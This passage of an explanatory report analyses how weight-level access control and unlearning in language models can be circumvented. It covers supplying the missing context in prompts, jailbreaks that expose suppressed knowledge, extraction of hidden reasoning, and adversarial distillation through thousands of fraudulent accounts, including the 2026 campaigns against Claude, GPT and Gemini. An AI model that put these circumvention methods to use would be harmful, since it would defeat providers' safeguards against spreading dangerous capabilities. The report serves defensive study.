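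Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. Writing $M$ for the original model, $\hat M$ for the unlearned one and $\hat X$ for questions on the forbidden subject, they express it as

$$M(\hat X)\approx\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X).$$

If the prompt puts the right text before the question, the unlearned model answers much as the original would have. The same argument applies to a model that never trained on the subject. Better removal cannot solve the problem, because removing the features that describe the subject would also damage the model's understanding of other things that share them, such as zebras.

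The paper contains no experiments, and the example makes the attacker's task look easier than it usually is. One sentence is enough to define a tiger, but a research field contains thousands of results that nobody could derive from general biology. The user would have to know what to supply and where to find it to reintroduce such a field. How much a model can infer also depends on its reasoning ability, so a module that withholds enough from today's models might withhold too little from stronger ones built on the same general knowledge.

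### Documents in the prompt

Users can paste in a paper instead of writing the missing material themselves. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on the filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from each of 1,000 abstracts of biology papers on the restricted subject. They asked for questions that an expert could answer unaided, a non-expert would find hard, and anyone could answer after reading the abstract. They then tested the models without the abstracts ("closed-book") and with them ("open-book").

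The filtered models did well when they were given the abstracts, because filtering had removed facts about the subject but not the ability to understand text about it. Models with circuit breaking did badly even when given the answer, because their training disrupts the processing of restricted text whatever its source. This is a good reason to combine filtering with circuit breaking in a hosted model, since users who can only send prompts cannot undo circuit breaking by fine-tuning. However, a journalist or student who pastes in a published virology paper may get a useless summary.

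The questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract at hand, so the test measures simple reading comprehension. It does not show whether a filtered model could compare twenty papers, notice that one of them is wrong, or explain why an experiment failed. Those tasks draw on background knowledge that no single abstract contains. A full model might have that knowledge, but the user would also have to supply it to a filtered model.

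Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will have to filter a model's inputs and outputs even if unlearning is perfect. They also note that such filters have limits, because whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context, and a user can divide a forbidden task into parts that each look innocent. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal that a particular request was on the right track. The user gets no such hint from a model that lacks the knowledge and simply answers badly.

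### When the model can search the web

Many assistants can search the web, so the model can fetch the missing documents itself, and the user doesn't need to know which paper to paste in. If the restricted knowledge is public and easy to find, switching off a module limits access to it much less than a closed-book test suggests.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this makes the model much more dangerous, because people who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves. Their argument is strong when the answer is on a single page, but weaker when the material is scattered, technical or in a foreign language and the model saves the user the work of finding and understanding it. Rauba and colleagues argue that dangerous information is already available elsewhere, and that the main risk is a model's ability to explain it step by step to people without the training to follow it.

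Much therefore depends on how well a model without the module can explain what it finds. GRAM's removal has the most effect on specialist terms, so the model might explain a difficult paper poorly, though it can also look up the terms with a search tool. The open-book test supplied the right passage, so it did not test whether a filtered model would search for the right things or pick out reliable results.

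On a hosted service, the provider can control the search tool as well as the weights. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. This would place access control outside the weights, where the provider can correct a document, record who used it and withdraw it immediately. But the model would have only the information it can read during a conversation, without the broader understanding that comes from training on a subject. The provider also cannot stop users from running their own searches and pasting in the results. Someone with an open-weight model can connect it to any search engine or private collection.

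### When the wrong person gets access

Weight-level access control relies on a separate system to decide which modules each request may use. If that system wrongly grants access, an attacker gets the full restricted capability without having to repeat questions, jailbreak the model or supply information.

Stolen accounts are the simplest case. Suppose that 500 people have access to the virology module and that each has a 0.5% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. By the formula for repeated tries, the chance that at least one account falls into the wrong hands is

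$$1-(1-0.005)^{500}\approx 92\%.$$

These numbers are only illustrative, and thefts are often correlated, since a break-in at one university can expose many accounts. Separate modules limit the damage, because a thief with a virologist's password gets the virology module but not the offensive cybersecurity one. The thief also loses access when the provider cancels the account.

A provider can also grant permission to the wrong person, give a laboratory more modules than it needs, or forget to withdraw access when someone changes jobs. The weights cannot correct these mistakes because the model cannot distinguish a wrongly approved request from a legitimate one.

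The risk is greater if software grants permissions on the basis of the request itself. In the scheme proposed by Rauba and colleagues, a component called the allocator sets the privilege level $g(x)$ for each request $x$. Their basic objective is to use as little privilege as possible while keeping the average quality of the answers above a target $u_0$:

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}_x[g(x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}]\ge u_0.$$

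This grants less privilege for easy requests than for hard ones, with no penalty for giving a difficult answer to the wrong person. A restricted question may well be a difficult one. Rauba and colleagues allow the allocator to consider the user's role and the level of risk, which access control would require. If the allocator also relies on the wording of the prompt, an attacker can try to mislead it much as a jailbreak misleads a model trained to refuse. Tying each module to a verified account avoids this, because then no text in the prompt can change the permissions.

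Even with the right permissions on file, the service might run a request with the wrong modules, because a server handles many users' requests at once and has to keep the correct settings attached to each. Services also store intermediate results to reuse when prompts begin the same way. If the virology module helped to compute a stored result, reusing it for a user without clearance could pass on some of the module's influence, so the provider would need a separate store for each set of permissions. After a user loses clearance, earlier answers about virology may also remain in the conversation, where the model can read them like any other document.

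GRAM has no operating record to show how common such errors would be, but they should be easier to detect than an unknown jailbreak. A provider could keep modules off by default and regularly send restricted test questions from accounts without clearance. A sudden improvement in the answers would suggest a module was on when it should have been off.

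## Training another model on the answers

A user who saves a hosted model's answers can train a second model on them and run it without the provider's controls. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, calls the first model the teacher and the second the student. Developers also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and Wildeford notes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Google Cloud and OpenAI offer distillation to customers as a service. Distillation becomes adversarial when someone uses it to copy a model's abilities without the developer's permission.

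### How distillation works

1. The user gathers a large number of questions on the subjects they want the student to learn.
2. The teacher answers them, and the user saves each question with its answer.
3. The user fine-tunes the student to give the same answers.
4. The user runs the student on their own computers, outside the reach of the provider's classifiers, account checks and module switches.

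If $Q$ is the collection of questions, $p_T$ the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ the student's, the training loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\Big[H\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ depends only on the teacher, so training can reduce only the second term, which is zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher. The student therefore learns to imitate the teacher with whatever modules were on when it answered. The text never shows how the teacher is divided into modules, so the student doesn't learn that division.

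### Copying with the restricted module on

A virologist with permission to use the virology module can ask it thousands of questions and train a student model on the answers. Weight-level access control doesn't prevent this, because the virologist is authorised. The student model then has some of the restricted knowledge in ordinary parameters with no access control, and the provider can't withdraw it, even by closing the virologist's account. Similarly, someone with the key to a Tiered Language Model can train a student model on the keyed arrangement's answers, and that student model won't need a key.

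Distillation also removes the main obstacle to relearning, which is finding texts that contain the restricted knowledge. The teacher generates those texts, already in question-and-answer form. In the Wikipedia experiment, a filtered model needed about 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered one. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, that would be 92,000 answers. The comparison is rough, since a focused answer may teach more than an encyclopedia article of the same length. The student would also learn the teacher's mistakes, and it would learn little about anything the questions didn't cover.

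A student that already has the knowledge in suppressed form might need far fewer answers, as password-locked models did.

The American think tank CNAS (2026) points out that companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights from theft, but that distillation gets around this protection because it doesn't require access to the weights.

### Copying with the module off

An unauthorised user can collect answers only from the reduced model. Let $\theta_c$ stand for the parameters that remain active, $\theta_m$ for those of the switched-off module, $X$ for the user's questions and $Y$ for the answers. The module plays no part in computing $Y$, so

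$$I(\theta_m;Y\mid\theta_c,X)=0,$$

where $I$ is again mutual information. Even someone who knew every active parameter would learn nothing further about the module from the answers, however many they collected. The answers can still reveal any restricted knowledge that the active parameters hold, such as what GRAM's core learned from restricted texts.

Suppressing knowledge in a model can also protect against distillation, as long as the suppression holds. When Lee and colleagues trained fresh networks on unlearned models' outputs, little of the suppressed knowledge carried over. But if a user finds a jailbreak, the suppressed knowledge appears in the answers, and a model trained on them can learn it.

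Harmless answers can teach skills that are also useful for harm, which is a more difficult problem. Someone who learns to read unfamiliar code, trace a fault and write a working fix has learned much of what an attacker needs to exploit that fault. If a provider switched off its offensive cybersecurity module but still offered excellent programming help, a student model trained on that help could become better at attacks, particularly if it already knew something about them.

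### OpenAI's transfer study

OpenAI studied this kind of transfer and published the results in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November 2026. The study focused mainly on protected reasoning, the intermediate steps that OpenAI's models write while working towards an answer. These steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out, and users see only a summary of them.

The researchers used a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks to train copies of the same pretrained student. The baseline student learned from what a user can normally see: final answers, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's exchanges with its tools. Another student was trained with access to the teacher's exact reasoning. The researchers compared the students' cyber capability.

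After the first fine-tuning, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). The researchers then trained both students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student with the exact reasoning stayed ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the baseline student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this result more favourably, as an advantage that persisted when the students could do more computation for each answer. This may be because exact traces teach a student to reason at length, which helps only if it has enough computation to do so.

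OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the transfer of offensive capability. The results moderately support this, because the benefit of the exact traces depended on how the student was trained and used afterwards. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that defences can look stronger than they are when researchers test them straight after distillation.

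The study's baseline also limits what a developer can conclude from it about access control. Both students had learned from the teacher's visible work, so the comparison measures what the hidden reasoning adds, not how much a student learns from the visible work alone. Hiding the reasoning leaves that learning in place, and *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that training on outputs that a provider's safeguards allow can partly circumvent those safeguards.

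The study did not use a teacher with a restricted module, either. To test one, researchers could collect answers to the same harmless programming questions from a GRAM model, once with its offensive cybersecurity module on and once with it off. They would train one student on each set, and a third on programming answers from another model of similar general ability. If the first student became better at attacks than the second, the module would be affecting even harmless answers. If the second did no better than the third, attackers would gain no advantage from training on the GRAM model's answers with the module off instead of the other model's.

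### The campaigns of 2026

Companies have reported large attempts to distil their hosted models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it believes the three companies went through resellers that manage large networks of accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

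Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It found the MiniMax campaign while the campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive advantage, but CNAS notes that Google did not say which ones.

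OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign to extract protected reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning where they could see it, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, activity began at a low level on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern. OpenAI linked related activity to a cluster of over 15,000 users and had stopped it by 28 July. These were attempts, and OpenAI gave no success rate, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* points out.

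OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people associated with Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether one actor was behind all the activity. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the attribution. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic made a second accusation against Moonshot in September, saying that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days.

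The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA joined the accusations the same month. They warned that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation on 9 September. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

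Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the firms they accuse, and outsiders cannot check the account records behind the accusations. The agencies' warning adds some weight to them. There is stronger evidence that large collection campaigns exist than there is for their effect, and Wildeford cautions that it is unclear how much capability they transfer.

Most of the reported campaigns targeted general abilities. Anthropic listed reasoning, programming and tool use among the targets of the three it described in February, but did not mention virology. The case closest to restricted knowledge involves GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Anthropic claims that Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing it, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A US government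 centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity so far, but that assessment does not show how much of the model's ability came from Claude or any other model. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

### What the new defences measure

Anthropic announced on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the number of reasoning tokens extracted in distillation attacks by about 90–99%, according to the Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Reasoning tokens are the text of the model's intermediate steps. The figure doesn't measure how many ordinary answers distillers still collect or how well the models trained on them perform. It is also Anthropic's own estimate, which can include only the extraction the company detects.

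The safeguards control how reasoning data moves between accounts, and a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract it. Accounts that keep trying face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million harmless ones. The company also says it has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic.

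OpenAI's figure comes from a test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt, adapting their approach to its responses. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the updated ones. In a second test, which targeted the reasoning behind the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The results combine attacks by six models that had no access to the system's internals, according to *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

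A low success rate hinders distillation more than a search for one hidden answer, because a student model needs many examples. If each success yields one reasoning trace, collecting a million traces takes about 1.9 million attempts at a success rate of 54.0% and 500 million at 0.2%. Each attempt costs money and gives the provider another chance to notice the campaign. OpenAI ran the test itself with attackers it had chosen, so attackers using methods it did not think of could succeed more often.

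Much of OpenAI's protection lies outside the weights. The company trains its models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts, but it also runs classifiers on inputs and outputs. GPT-6.2's reasoning is tied to the conversation that produced it, so if someone rewrites an earlier message, the service discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can't read GPT-6.2's reasoning.

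Both figures concern hidden reasoning, and neither company tested a restricted module. But a virologist with the module switched on receives restricted knowledge in the answers themselves. Those answers could be used as training data even if the reasoning were perfectly protected, and the baseline student model in OpenAI's study learned from visible outputs of this kind.

### Limits on accounts and volume

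Access control built into a model's weights cannot detect that a request belongs to a distillation campaign. The weights don't change while the model answers questions, and the model processes each request with only its own conversation, so it handles a distiller's ten-thousandth question as if it were the first. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which looks harmless alone. When variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, they show that someone is collecting training data. Detecting this pattern requires the provider's records across accounts.

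If a distiller controls $a$ accounts and each collects $q$ answers a day, averaging $t$ tokens, the amount of training text after $d$ days is

$$T=a\,q\,t\,d.$$

A cap on each account limits $q$, but the distiller can make up for that by adding accounts. The reported campaigns spread their requests widely, as these averages show:

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
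| Three developers, reported by Anthropic in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 700 |
| Moonshot over ten days, reported by Anthropic in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Attempts on 24 and 25 July, reported by OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

Four requests in two days, or even 56 in ten days, would not make an account stand out by volume. Providers therefore look for signs that accounts belong together, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. OKdiario reports that each week OpenAI acts against several thousand to tens of thousands of accounts involved in distillation, and that it acts against a whole network once it confirms a violation. Both companies also share technical indicators with other providers, so that a network banned from one service can't simply move to another. Bans alone do not end a campaign, because resellers replace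 the accounts they lose.

Weight-level access control could make such limits more effective by reducing the number of accounts useful to a distiller. Suppose the provider allows each authorised user 50 answers a day from the virology module, at 1,000 tokens each. One dishonest user would need about five years to collect 92 million tokens, the amount used in the Wikipedia test. With 24,000 accounts under the same cap, a distiller could collect them in less than two hours. Fraudulent accounts are easy to create in bulk when anyone can sign up, but each account with access to the virology module would have to pass the provider's vetting.

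Because the provider controls when GRAM's virology module is on, it can also count every request that uses the module and limit those requests more tightly than ordinary ones. With a single undivided model, the provider needs a classifier to predict from the text which requests concern virology, and a distiller can try to disguise them. These advantages of GRAM are inferred from its design, and nobody has tested them in a real service.

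Vetting is still a weak point. Anthropic said that people most often set up fraudulent accounts through its security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups, and it has since tightened verification for all three. A provider would probably grant access to an offensive cybersecurity module through a security research programme. A tight cap on requests also hinders honest users, since a laboratory that uses a model to screen thousands of papers may send as many requests as a distiller. The provider could raise the cap for a particular project and check whether the questions match the project's stated purpose. A cap does not help when a single answer is harmful enough by itself.

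These measures all require the provider to run the model. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can generate answers privately, so they can distill without limit from any restricted module in the file, or from whatever a working key unlocks. If the developer left the module out, the downloader can copy only the reduced model, which they already have.
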